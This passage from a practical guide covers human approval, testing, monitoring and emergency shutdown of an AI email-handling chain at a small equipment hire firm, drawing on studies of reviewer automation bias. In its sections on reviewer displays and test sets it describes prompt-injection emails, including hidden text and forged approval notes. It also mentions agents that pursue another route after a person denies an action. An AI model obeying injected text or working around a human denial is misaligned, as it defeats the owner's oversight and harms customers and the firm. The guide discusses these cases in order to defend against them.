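
On these figures, a person should approve credits and new end dates, but not ordinary replies or changes to the sheet. A wrong row in the sheet costs only $3 because staff can restore the old value, but a wasted trip costs $120 because nobody can undo it. The credit row leaves out credits that the chain should have issued but didn't, because the chain requests approval only for actions it proposes.

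Better checks lower e. If comparing each credit with the yard's records cut wrong credits from 5% to 1%, an approval would save only 25 cents. The reviewer should then see only the credits the check held.

The number of actions a month doesn't affect this comparison directly, because each approval adds the same cost and the same expected saving. But more actions take more hours to review, and they can lower c, because people who see hundreds of requests look at each one less closely. The formula fails for a loss that would close the business, so a person should approve every action that could cause one, however rarely it goes wrong.

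n8n's guide to human oversight sets a lower bar. It recommends review whenever an output reaches people outside the organisation, and says that builders can skip it for low-stakes internal material and actions that are easy to reverse. At the hire firm, that would mean approving all 600 replies a month.

### Four ways to involve a person

The strictest arrangement is to have a person approve every action. Nothing leaves the firm without approval, but a customer who asks about opening hours on Friday evening may wait until Monday for an answer.

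Requiring approval only for items that a check has held is quicker. In an example from Zapier, a filter sends only orders above $10,000 to a person, who investigates each one. If the person approves the order, the chain creates an invoice. Otherwise, it opens a support ticket. A fixed limit is easy to set up, but a thief who learns it can stay below it. The hire firm would do better to hold messages that don't match its records.

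A third option is to save a draft instead of sending the message. Nothing is sent unless someone acts, and staff can correct the text in their usual email program. But drafts can create work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts a model wrote for them. The system drafted answers to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which editing the drafts often took more work than they saved. Questions about hire dates are simpler than medical ones, so these results may not apply, and the owner should measure how many drafts staff send unchanged. For a credit, the chain can add a row to a list of proposed payments for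 someone to pay by hand.

Reviewing afterwards works for actions that staff can undo before anyone relies on them. Checking the day's changes to the customer sheet each evening would be enough, but only if the older chain didn't text the driver until the next morning.

### How a run waits for an answer

Zapier's Request Approval action, which needs a paid account, pauses the run and notifies one or more reviewers by email, in Slack or through another chain. The reviewers can approve, decline or change the data. In n8n, the Slack, Gmail and Microsoft Teams nodes can send a message with Approve and Reject buttons and wait for the response.

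The builder also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Zapier offers two settings. "End run" stops the chain, which leaves the customer without a reply. "Skip and continue" lets the run proceed without a response, so if the next step issues the credit, it does so without anyone's approval. It is safer to continue into a set of paths where only an explicit approval leads to the credit. A path that tests for "not rejected" would also issue the credit when nobody answered.

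Sarvia's *Production AI Playbook: Human Oversight*, public template #13849 on n8n, handles all three outcomes. Someone submits content through a form and chooses Slack or email for the review. An AI agent connected to a ChatGPT model improves the text. A Switch node then routes the review request to the chosen channel, and the run pauses.

After the pause, another Switch node first checks for response data. If there is none, the request has timed out and the chain escalates it to a manager. Otherwise, the chain publishes the content if the reviewer approved it and follows a separate branch if the reviewer rejected it. Tang and colleagues chose the template as a case study and conclude that a model's output should count as a proposal until a person has decided on it.

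The hire firm would have to adapt the template. The owner should choose a fixed review channel, because here a stranger starts the run. An email to the manager only notifies them unless the builder makes it a second approval request with its own timeout. n8n suggests a timeout of two to four hours for routine decisions, but if a message arrives at 6 p.m., even a four-hour timeout expires before anyone is back at work.

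The approval step should come after step B and before any step that uses B's values. Suppose a reviewer corrects order number 4417 to 4471. If step C has already written its reply, the reply still names the wrong order. The builder also has to map the corrected number, not the original, into every later step that uses it. If the draft reply needs approval too, the chain should send the stored text that the reviewer saw, without running the model again.

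For an agent step, the pause has to come between the agent and its tool. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* explains how to attach a review step to a particular tool. The run then pauses whenever the agent tries to use that tool, and a denial cancels the action.

When a person denies a request, n8n tells the agent, which may then look for another way to do the job. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. If the hire firm's agent could issue a credit either through the payment service or by editing an invoice, both tools would need approval.

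### What the reviewer needs to see

A request that reads "Credit $80 to order 4417?" gives the reviewer nothing to compare, so the easiest answer is yes.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the contents of an approval request matter in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 actions proposed by an AI agent. Half broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows only summary totals to go to an auditor, and the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is correct, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

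| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

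Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect brought a further gain, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be zero. In the hardest cases, where a violation depended on links across several steps, both groups with fuller displays still approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions.

The hire firm's approval request should include the customer's whole email, the proposed action with its exact values, and the values they would replace. It should also include a record from outside the email, in this case the yard's note that the machine on order 4417 is still on site. For a new end date, the request should include the effect, "the driver will collect this machine tomorrow", because the change to the sheet looks harmless on its own.

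n8n supplies the tool's name and the values the model filled in, but the builder must add the email and the order record to the approval message. A summary written by the model is a poor substitute for the email because it would repeat the model's misreading. The email should appear as plain text, which exposes instructions hidden in white text on a white background. It should also appear separately from the firm's own records, because a sender can try to fool the reviewer with a forged note saying that the owner has already agreed.

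### How often reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

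Another medical study is closer to the hire firm's work. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

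Recent figures from software development are worse. Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

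An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the figures when it made that check the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

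### When review works

Reviewers do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

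These participants answered only 18 requests, each written in plain language that named the money, data or people involved. They also judged some actions much more strictly than others, approving an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Similarly, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual commands. People seem to engage more with a request when they understand its consequences, though users may have rejected some plans as a matter of taste.

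Asking the approver a specific question also helps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible failure. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In about a third of the tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look again. Those who tested a particular requirement were far more likely to find the defect. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when people recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

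Participants' confidence was little help in identifying remaining defects. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where a defect remained. Seeing a failure may have made them more alert only briefly. They fixed half the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the actual drop may be smaller.

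The effort of checking also affects whether people do it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that over-reliance falls when explanations make checking easier than doing the task alone, and when people are asked to decide before they see the AI's answer.

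The hire firm could use that last method for credits. An n8n form can pause the run, show a member of staff the customer's email and ask for the order number, without showing step B's answer. A fixed step then compares the number they type with step B's. Someone who read "it was 4471 that went back early" would probably type 4471, which doesn't match step B's 4417, so the credit would be stopped. This takes longer than pressing a button, but staff can't do it without reading the email.

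Some decisions shouldn't go to a reviewer. In Yan's study, another group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions those rules sent them. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The hire firm's limit of one credit per order works the same way.

The owner should also be cautious about using approval rates to decide when to stop reviewing, because a very high rate can mean either that the chain is excellent or that the reviewer approves everything. n8n calls a 99% approval rate a strong signal that a step can run by itself with occasional spot checks. Inserting a known mistake now and then would help the owner tell whether the reviewer is catching errors.

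### All 600 messages or the 52 held

At three minutes each, reviewing all 600 messages takes 30 hours a month, while reviewing only the 52 that the earlier checks held takes 2.6 hours. Three minutes is enough to compare and decide, but rewriting a bad reply takes longer.

If every run is reviewed, a person sees all 58 bad runs; under the second option, a person sees 41 of them. How many get through depends on how well the reviewer spots them.

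| Errors the reviewer catches | Bad runs that get through, all 600 reviewed | Bad runs that get through, 52 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 17 |
| 80% | 12 | 25 |
| One third | 39 | 44 |

Reviewing everything stops more errors than selective review at the same catch rate, but the rates are unlikely to be the same. Someone who approves all 600 sees nearly 30 messages each working day, nine out of ten of them correct, while someone who reviews only the held messages sees two or three a day, most of them wrong, and the request can state which check failed. If the first person catches a third of the errors, as the doctors did, and the second catches 80%, then 39 bad runs get through with full review and 25 with selective review.

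Even with a perfect reviewer, full review would take 27.4 more hours a month to stop 17 more bad runs. That is about 1.6 hours of review for each bad run stopped, and a bad run costs the firm only about $15 on the earlier estimates.

The 17 mistakes that pass the checks look plausible. If a customer has returned two machines, step B may pick the wrong one, and the credit goes through because the yard confirms that return. Step C may quote last year's price in an otherwise sensible reply. Step A may label a cancellation as a general question, so the customer gets a polite answer but the hire stays in place. Selective review also misses false claims that agree with the firm's records, but these aren't among the 17 because the chain read them correctly.

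Many of the 17 probably come from customers with several orders, since more than half of those customers' messages led to a bad run in the earlier breakdown. A fixed step can hold every email that mentions more than one order number. This would add at most 60 approvals a month, which would take three hours. If the reviewer catches half the errors, each approval would save about $4 and cost $1.

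## Testing and monitoring a chain with a small staff

Someone at the hire firm has to notice when its checks and approvals stop working. In a firm of twelve, that person also answers the phone and books deliveries, so testing and monitoring have to fit into a few hours a month.

### What surveys show about small firms

Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in some part of their work from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Use grew over those months in firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly in smaller ones. The gap was wider across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, where 17.4% of small firms and 52.0% of large ones used AI in 2025 (OECD, 2026).

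Two surveys report much higher figures because their samples don't represent small firms in general. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) found that 54% of nearly 700 British chamber-of-commerce members used AI. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) put the share at 61% in twelve countries, but its respondents came from online platforms such as Amazon, so their firms already used digital tools.

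Few of these firms seem to have a chain like the hire firm's. Among the AI users that Bianchini and colleagues surveyed, about three quarters used ready-made tools for isolated tasks. Only 3.6% used AI agents, mostly for multi-step work such as handling bookings or invoices. In the British sample, 95% of AI users said that people still did most tasks.

The evidence on who builds the chains is indirect. When firms in the twelve-country survey needed digital skills, 32% searched the internet, 29% hired consultants, 24% asked friends and family, and 21% asked a generative AI tool. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) found that the person in charge of security at a small business was most often an office manager and very rarely someone in an IT role. The same person may well look after the chains.

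Written rules and training are uncommon. Among British businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it. OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* describes a representative survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in late 2024, in which a third or fewer of those using generative AI were training staff or setting internal guidelines. In the U.S. Chamber Foundation's *Half of small business workers use AI*, about one in ten respondents reported being offered formal AI training.

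The figures on review look better, but they are self-reported and may not apply to unattended chains. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* is based on interviews with 3,500 British firms with at least five employees in early 2025. Among the firms using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of what it produced, and only 2% reported none. But 85% of them were using AI to process or generate text, and staff who ask a chatbot for a paragraph usually read it before they use it, whereas nobody reads the output of an unattended chain before it is used.

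None of these surveys provides good evidence on how small firms monitor a chain after switching it on, or on how many wrong actions they discover. Surveys by automation or security vendors are a poor substitute, because the respondents are often customers and the vendor benefits from a striking result. The hire firm's owner therefore has to work out a monitoring routine from the chain's own volumes and costs.

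### Collecting messages and writing down the right results

The owner starts with a test set, a collection of messages with the right result written beside each one. n8n's *Understand why to test* recommends a handful of examples while building a chain and a larger set, drawn from real runs, once the chain is live. The hire firm already has three months of email, about 1,800 messages.

The test set should have two parts with separate scores. For the first, the owner uses random numbers to pick 200 of the 1,800 messages from the inbox, because the run history leaves out any email that never started a run. This part shows how often the chain goes wrong on ordinary mail. The second part contains about 50 messages chosen because they are rare, costly or hostile. A combined average would depend mainly on how many hard cases the set included.

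| Chosen message | Right result |
|---|---|
| A customer has 4417 on site but returned 4471 early | Order 4471, or a hold for staff. Nothing changes on 4417 |
| A customer reports an injury | Staff get it at once, and the chain admits no fault |
| A stranger writes that the machine on 4471 is ready for collection | No new end date and no text to the driver |
| A customer quotes a forged promise of a credit | No credit, and a hold for staff |
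| Hidden text asks for a month's free hire | An answer to the visible question, with no promise |
| A customer asks two unrelated questions | Both answered, or a hold for staff |

The firm may never have received some of these, so the owner will have to write them. A language model can supply variations, but they tend to be clearer than real customers' messages, so they are unsuitable for the random part.

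Whoever writes down the right results should do so before seeing the chain's answers, as with credit approvals. If two members of staff disagree about what a customer wanted, the right result is a hold. Writing down results for the 250 messages takes a little over eight hours at two minutes each, and it only has to be done once.

The owner should replace customers' names and phone numbers in test data with invented ones, but keep the spelling mistakes, quoted replies and odd layout that cause many of the errors. Test data can stay on a platform longer than ordinary data. Zapier keeps content from tests until the customer deletes the chain, according to its *Data Retention/Deletion/Export*.

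### Running the chain with its outside actions switched off

The simplest test method, which works on any platform, is to copy the chain, change the trigger so that each row of a test spreadsheet starts a run, and replace every outside action with a step that writes the intended action back to that row. A row might then read "credit $80 to order 4471" or "email this text to this address", and a formula can compare that action with the correct one.

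The copy also needs its own customer sheet. If it wrote to the real one, the older chain would read the new end dates and text the driver. The copy needs old order records too, because an email from September about a machine that was still on site will get a different answer if the chain looks up the order in December, after the machine has come back. For messages that depend on a record, the owner has to restore the record as it stood when the email arrived. Giving the copy read-only connections is a useful precaution, because an action the owner forgot to remove will then fail.

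n8n has tools for much of this work. n8n's *Run quick evaluations* describes a test that sends the examples through the workflow one at a time and writes each output beside the expected one. An n8n node can also check whether the workflow is under evaluation and choose a different branch if it is. The owner could put the outside actions on the branch for live runs and test the real chain, with no copy to keep up to date. The danger is that someone later adds an email step before the branch, and the next test sends 250 emails.

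The owner should also test the fixed checks without the model. A few hostile emails reveal little about a model that resists most attacks. If each email had a 1% chance of success, all 15 in a set would fail 86% of the time. So for one round, the owner replaces step B's output with the worst values an attacker could want, such as another customer's order number, an end date of tomorrow or a sentence of instructions in the order field. The checks should stop all of them. Fixed rules give the same result for the same input, so one failure shows a gap, and a pass remains valid until someone edits the chain or the records it uses.

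### Scoring every step as well as the result

A run can produce the right result even when one of its steps is wrong. For example, step B might invent an amount for a message that never leads to a credit. A run can also fail when all three model steps are right, if the builder mapped the wrong field. The owner therefore needs to score each step and the final actions separately.

hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025), a guide for software developers, recommends recording everything from the trigger to the business outcome, including approvals and database changes. It then suggests a table that sets the last successful step against the first failure. Suppose the owner puts the 200 random messages through the original chain, before adding any checks.

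| Last step that was right | First step that was wrong | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | A's label | 6 |
| A | B's fields | 10 |
| B | C's reply | 4 |
| C | None | 180 |

These counts also provide the figures for the product formula. Step B was right on 184 of the 194 messages that step A had labelled correctly, and step C was right on 180 of those 184. The guide advises starting with early steps, and the hire firm's cost estimates also support fixing step B before step C.

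Labels, dates and order numbers are easy to score automatically, but free text isn't. n8n's *Use metrics to measure quality* lists five ready-made scores. "Categorization" gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and "String Similarity" measures how many characters differ. Two others use a language model to rate correctness and helpfulness from 1 to 5. The last records whether the run used tools.

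Similarity scores and averages can hide serious mistakes. A 200-character reply that names order 4417 instead of 4471 differs from the right reply in two characters, so its similarity score would be about 99%. The owner should extract the order number and require an exact match. If 19 replies earn a 5 and one earns a 1 for promising a free month's hire, the average is 4.8. A count of failed replies is more useful, and a person should read the failures and a few of the passes, since the model that grades the replies can be wrong too.

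n8n also lets the builder define a score, which could be 1 only if the order, the recipient and the action are all correct. Scored tests come with the Pro and Enterprise cloud plans and with self-hosted Enterprise. Registered users of the free Community edition and customers on the Starter plan can use them for one workflow. That covers the inbox chain but leaves the Friday reminder chain to the spreadsheet method.

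### What a sample can and can't show

The 200 messages produced 20 bad runs, or 10%, but another 200 would probably give a different number. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 15%, or 40 to 90 bad runs a month at 600 messages. The earlier estimate of 58 is well inside that range, but the range is wide enough to change which protections are worth paying for.

A chain can still produce errors even if a test sample shows none. If the true error rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably possible, about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 runs without an error, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 18 bad runs in a month of 600.

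| Runs checked, none wrong | True rate could still be | Bad runs a month at that rate | Chance of a clean sample if 3% are wrong | Chance if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 35 | 22% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 18 | 5% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 3 | almost 0 | 0.2% |

The 3% column matters most to the hire firm because, on the earlier estimate, 17 of the 548 runs that pass the checks each month (about 3%) are still wrong. An owner who reads 50 of those 548 runs at random has about a one in five chance of finding no errors.

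The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the messages differ, so running fifty messages four times each does not give a sample of 200. Repeats are useful for the chosen cases because they show whether the model changes its answer to the same email, but they add little to the estimate for ordinary mail. A sample with no errors from a quiet February is also weak evidence of how the chain will perform in the spring building season.

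Sampling is even less useful for catching the rare, costly reply described earlier. If such a reply occurs once in 6,000, the owner would have to read about 18,000 replies, or 30 months of mail, to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Uncommon messages need their own sample. Only about five of 50 random messages will mention several orders, although such messages accounted for more than half of the bad runs in the earlier breakdown. The owner can sample 50 messages of each kind, then estimate the overall error rate by weighting the error rate for ordinary messages by 0.9 and the rate for multiple-order messages by 0.1.

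Comparing two versions of a chain takes fewer messages if both handle the same ones, because the owner can ignore every message on which they agree. Suppose a new instruction for step B fixes six messages and breaks two. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. They would produce a split at least as uneven as nine fixed and one broken only about 2% of the time.

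### A monthly routine for the hire firm

A test set only shows how the chain handles old mail, so the owner also needs a record of live runs. A spreadsheet with one row per run is enough. The chain should add the row immediately after the trigger and complete it at the end, so that a run that stops halfway leaves an incomplete row. Each row should record the time, a link to the email, step A's label, step B's fields, the result of each check, the name of anyone who approved an action, the reference number of any credit, and the model and chain version used. The link keeps the customer's words out of the spreadsheet, where a later chain might pass them to a model.

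Every week, a staff member reviews 12 randomly chosen runs that nobody has reviewed. For each one, they open the email, decide what should have happened, and only then look at what the chain did. They check the Sent folder and the order record as well as the log. The purpose is to detect a change in the error rate. If the usual 3% of runs are wrong, two or more errors will appear in about one week in twenty. If the rate rises to 10%, that will happen in about one week in three, and at least once in four weeks about 80% of the time. Reviewing 52 runs a month will catch only one or two of the 17 bad runs.

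Alerts are faster, but they cover only what the owner thought to count. n8n's *AI Security Monitoring* (2026), a vendor's guide written for firms with a security team, recommends recording a model's normal behaviour and flagging changes, such as a sudden rise in blocked outputs or a series of nearly identical messages. The hire firm can do a simple version of this with a daily chain that totals the log entries and has no model step.

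| What to count | Alert when | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, normally 27 a working day | None by noon, or more than 60 | A broken trigger, a loop or a flood |
| Messages from one sender | More than five in a day | Someone testing attacks |
| Order details sent to an address not on the order | Any | A fault in the recipient limit |
| Credits, normally $120 a working day | More than $300 in a day, or a second one on the same order | Theft, or a retry that paid twice |
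| New end dates, normally three a working day | More than eight | False collection requests |
| Messages held for staff, normally 12 a week | More than 24 | A changed model or a faulty check |

The limits are starting points that the owner should adjust after a month of real counts. Reading a few of that month's runs first helps avoid treating an existing fault as normal. The daily chain should email a short summary even when nothing is unusual, because if the platform is down or a connection has expired, no alert can go out and the missing summary will be the only warning.

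Planted messages test parts of the live chain that the copy can't, including the trigger and the real connections. The owner creates a customer and an order in the firm's name, using the firm's card, and sends four emails a week from an outside address. One is routine, one mentions two orders, one makes a false claim about a return, and one contains an injection. The driver needs to know which order is fake. The owner should change the wording from time to time and leave these messages out of the error rate, since they are neither random nor typical.

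Once a month, someone compares the payment service's list of credits with the log. This catches credits the chain never recorded, such as one made with a stolen token. The same person can add the month's phone complaints to the log, since the chain doesn't record them and a complaint such as "that isn't what I asked" can reveal a bad run.

| Task | How often | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Read 12 random runs at three minutes each | weekly | 2.6 |
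| Read the daily summary and follow up alerts | every working day | 0.7 |
| Send and check four planted messages | weekly | 0.6 |
| Compare credits and complaints with the log | monthly | 0.5 |
| Rerun the test set | about once a quarter, three hours each time | 1.0 |

The total is 5.4 hours a month, on top of the time staff spend on held messages and approvals. At the $20 an hour assumed for approvals, that costs $108. If a fault raised the share of bad runs that get through from 3% to 10%, about 38 more would get through each month, costing $570 at $15 each. Finding such a fault two months sooner would save enough to pay for more than ten months of monitoring.

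A firm that can't spare five hours should probably keep the summary, the alerts and the monthly comparison of credits, which take a little over an hour. It can then read 12 runs a month instead of 52, but it will take much longer to notice a slow decline. Preferably, someone other than the chain's builder should read the runs, and a second person needs to know the routine before the first goes on holiday.

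### What run histories keep and what they miss

The platform's run history helps trace a single bad run. Zapier's history shows what data each step received and sent, when the run happened, and which version of the chain it used. The owner can search by version, which helps if complaints began soon after an edit.

Zapier guarantees at most 60 days of run history and displays up to 10,000 runs, and some data may disappear after only 29 days. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can shorten this to between 7 and 30 days for the whole account, and the deletion is permanent. Backups may hold the content for up to four months, but the owner shouldn't count on them for an investigation. An owner who wants complete records should export the history every two weeks, because a monthly export could miss a day or two. Otherwise, if a customer disputes a September credit in December, the run will no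 longer appear in the history.

Even a complete history omits several signs of trouble. An email that never triggered the chain has no run, so the owner can find it only by comparing the number of emails in the inbox with the number of rows in the log. A silent failure such as a wrong end date appears in the inbox chain's history as an ordinary update, and the resulting wasted trip appears in the older chain's history as an ordinary text message, with nothing to connect the two. The history may show that a person approved a credit, but not whether they read the email. Deleting a completed run on Zapier removes only the record, so an empty history doesn't mean that nothing happened.

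### Retesting when the model changes

A chain can start behaving differently even if nobody at the firm has edited it. AI companies retire old models, and a model name that points to the latest version can start pointing to a different model. A platform that chooses the model for its customers can also switch models. Where the platform allows it, the owner should select a fixed version, record its name in the log, and have the AI company's retirement notices sent to an inbox someone reads.

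n8n advises running the whole test set again after fixing a bug, because a repair can break something else, and adding the message that revealed the bug to the set. The same full retest makes sense after a change of model, a new instruction, an extra field in a prompt or a new price list. Old right answers can expire as well. If the daily rate for a generator rises from $40 to $45, a reply that quotes $40 is now wrong, and the owner has to correct the test set before using it.

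Running 250 messages through three steps takes 750 model calls, which cost only about 30 cents at the prices used earlier. Reading the replies takes most of the three hours, and the owner can shorten that by starting with the messages where the old and new models disagree. Messages where they agree still need occasional checks, since both models can be wrong.

A new model can score better overall and still do worse on the most important messages. Suppose it correctly labels nine routine messages that the current model gets wrong, but starts labeling injury reports as general questions. The owner shouldn't switch, even though the total improves by several messages. For some of the chosen test cases, any failure should therefore block the change, whatever the overall score.

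If the new model passes, the owner can run it beside the old one for a week, with the new model writing only to the log. About 140 live messages will pass through both. This is too small a sample to detect a small difference in accuracy, but the trial may reveal a practical fault that the old emails didn't, such as dates in a format the customer sheet can't read. The old model must still be available for the trial, so the retest should begin when the retirement notice arrives. Starting then also leaves time to rewrite step B's instructions and test again.

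## Stopping a chain and repairing what it did

Suppose the hire firm's owner adds a rule at 5 p.m. on a Friday, meant to credit one day's hire, $40, to customers whose equipment arrived late. The owner forgets to include the lateness condition, so the chain credits $40 to every customer who writes about an order. The Friday reminders have just gone out, and 30 customers reply before the office opens at 8 a.m. on Monday. The firm owes none of them anything, but unless something limits total credits, it has credited them $1,200.

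The owner may want to correct the rule first. But every new email starts another run, so it is safer to stop the chain and then work in this order:

1. Switch off the chain and every chain that acts on its results.
2. Withdraw its connections, starting with the payment service.
3. Find all the runs that the fault affected.
4. Correct the records.
5. Tell the people affected.
6. Restart the chain with an approval step before the action that went wrong.

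The owner's map shows which other chains to switch off. The one that texts the driver has to be off before anyone corrects an end date, because it would treat the correction as a new date and send the driver out again.

Withdrawing the chain's connection in the payment service's own settings stops payments even from runs that the platform can't cancel. If the chain has its own account, staff can keep working in theirs. *How to troubleshoot held Zap or step runs* lists a disconnected app as one reason Zapier puts runs on hold. The owner should delete those held runs before reconnecting the payment service, or someone may later release them and issue the same faulty credits.

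### Runs that survive the off switch

Switching off a chain stops new runs, but runs already started may be waiting for an approval, a retry or the end of a delay. What happens to them depends on the platform.

According to Zapier's *Common Problems with Delay*, a delayed run ends if the chain is off when the delay runs out, and it doesn't resume later. Editing the chain during the delay has the same effect. This stops faulty runs but also loses good ones. For example, a reminder delayed until Tuesday is lost if the owner edits its chain on Monday. Held runs need to be dealt with separately. Gwen (2022), in *Cancelling held runs?*, had about 90 that were due to resume after the webinar they concerned, and was advised to delete them even though the chain was already off. The owner should also look for runs marked "Scheduled", which Zapier will retry automatically after an error.

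In Power Automate, the "Cancel all flow runs" command cancels existing runs, but new ones can still start unless the owner also turns off the flow. Approval requests can outlast both the flow and its runs. In *Loop and thousands of still running executions*, o365_comunity asked whether deleting a flow would remove thousands of runs with pending approvals. Microsoft's support team replied that deletion doesn't affect active approvals, and advised turning off the flow and then cancelling the approvals. If the approvals stay active, someone clearing a backlog on Tuesday could approve one of the weekend's credits.

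Stopping a workflow in n8n requires the "Unpublish" command. Deleting the trigger and saving isn't enough, because the published version keeps running. *(v2.4.6) Schedule Trigger did not auto unpublish when deactivated/deleted* is a user's report of this problem. Restarting the server doesn't clear every run either, because n8n stores any wait longer than 65 seconds in its database and reloads it afterwards, as a reply in *What happens to wait when the server goes down?* explains. This protects genuine runs during an update, but it also means that faulty runs can resume after a restart.

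Faults in the software can make this worse. In *Wait Node Stuck on Execution When Time Is in the Past*, a user reports that old waiting runs emailed clients' sales leads every hour, more than a day after the workflows were switched off. On Make, users in *I am trying to delete some of INCOMPLETE EXECUTIONS* couldn't delete stored runs because Make was still processing them. These are single reports, some about old versions, so they don't show how common the problem is. They are still a good reason to watch the Sent folder and the payment account for an hour after switching a chain off.

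Long delays are easy to forget. *Object Workflow deactivated but delayed Task Creation still occurs* reports that one company deactivated a workflow in Oracle's business software in April 2026, but the workflow kept creating tasks, apparently because it had scheduled each one 184 days ahead. In the email marketing service GetResponse, *What happens when I unpublish a workflow?* explains, contacts stay at their current step when the owner unpublishes a workflow and should move forward when the owner publishes it again. A faulty message could therefore go out weeks after the repair.

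The owner can test this in advance with a copy of the chain that has a ten-minute delay and emails only the firm. Switching the copy off five minutes into a run shows what the platform does with a run that is still waiting. In a real emergency, the owner should export the run history before deleting any runs, because the repair depends on that history.

### Finding the runs and correcting the records

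The search should start from when the faulty version went live, which may be days before the first complaint. The owner can take every run of that version from the log and compare the runs with the payment service's own list of credits. Filtering for failed runs would miss all 30 credits, since they went through. Runs that stopped halfway need checking too, because a customer may have received an email about a credit that the firm never paid.

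What the firm can do about each action depends on whether it can be reversed.

| Type of action | Examples at the hire firm | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A wrong date in the customer sheet that nobody has used; a text still waiting to go out | Restore the old value or delete the waiting run |
| Can only be compensated | A wrong credit; a wasted trip; a discount that a customer relied on | Agree a repayment, pay the cost or honour the offer |
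| Impossible to undo | A reply the customer has read; personal details sent to a stranger | Send a correction and limit further harm |

An action can become harder to reverse with time. A wrong end date, for example, is harder to correct once the driver's chain has read it. A short delay before an outside action keeps it reversible for longer. In *Would delete execution button delete the execution from running?*, Rushit_Ghori had published a faulty change to an n8n workflow, but a wait step had kept the affected runs pending, so they could still be deleted. If the hire firm held each reply for 30 minutes, few customers would mind, but nobody would catch a mistake at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

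The owner has to decide whether to ask customers to return the 30 credits. Charging their cards again without asking could cause more trouble than the original mistake. The firm could offer to deduct $40 from the next invoice and write off the rest. Staff should first phone anyone who may act on wrong information, such as a customer who expects a collection that nobody will make. They can email the others to say what was wrong, what the firm has corrected and whom to call. A person should write the email, because the firm can't yet trust the model steps.

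The faulty case then goes into the test set, and the owner restarts the chain with a person approving every credit. At about 60 credits a month, that person checks roughly 30 in two weeks. Even if all 30 are right, the true error rate could still be about 10%, so two weeks without an error are weak grounds for removing the approval step.

### Numbers that stop a second payment

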